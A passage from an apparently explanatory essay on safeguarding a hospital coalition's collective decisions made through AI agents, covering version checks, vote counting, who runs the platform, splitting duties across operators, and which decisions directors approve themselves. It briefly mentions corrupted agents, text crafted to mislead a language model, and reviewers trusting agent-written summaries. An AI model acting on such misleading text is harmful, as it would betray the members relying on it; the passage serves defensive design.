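| The version of the model | Members' delegates change without notice | Each member checks which version is running |
| The count | The announced result is false | Members recount from signed votes |

Checking which version is running depends on secure enclaves, which have the weaknesses described earlier. A public record of signed votes also makes bribery easier, so it suits some decisions better than others.

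A neutral company could run the platform, but the dominant actor may be its largest customer or may buy it. A public body is harder to buy and could offer the service to everyone, which ARIA's funding of open-source tools might eventually make possible. But if the dominant actor is the government, a public platform gives it access to the membership list. The members could own the platform together, since its cost hardly grows with membership. But they would have to build it before they needed it, and an infiltrator could get a job there.

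Splitting the work seems safer than searching for one trustworthy operator. The ten hospitals might have one organisation hold the membership list, another carry the messages and a third count the votes, with each preferably in a different country. The supplier would then need to corrupt all three to falsify a decision unnoticed, although any one of them could still cause delays.

### What people should approve themselves

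Requiring human sign-off limits what a corrupted agent can do alone, and a text designed to mislead a language model may just look odd to a person. But the person usually relies on a summary that the agent wrote, and someone who has to approve 200 decisions a day will probably stop checking each one. In Anthropic's Project Deal, most people with the weaker agent didn't notice that they were getting worse terms.

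The hospitals' directors should therefore make for themselves the few decisions that are hard to undo, such as accepting the founding terms, releasing the shared fund, expelling a member and starting the boycott. For these, each director could read the full text, along with a summary from a different supplier's model. They could then call each other on an ordinary phone line and read out a short code that each has computed from their copy of the text. If the platform has shown one of them a different version, the codes won't match.
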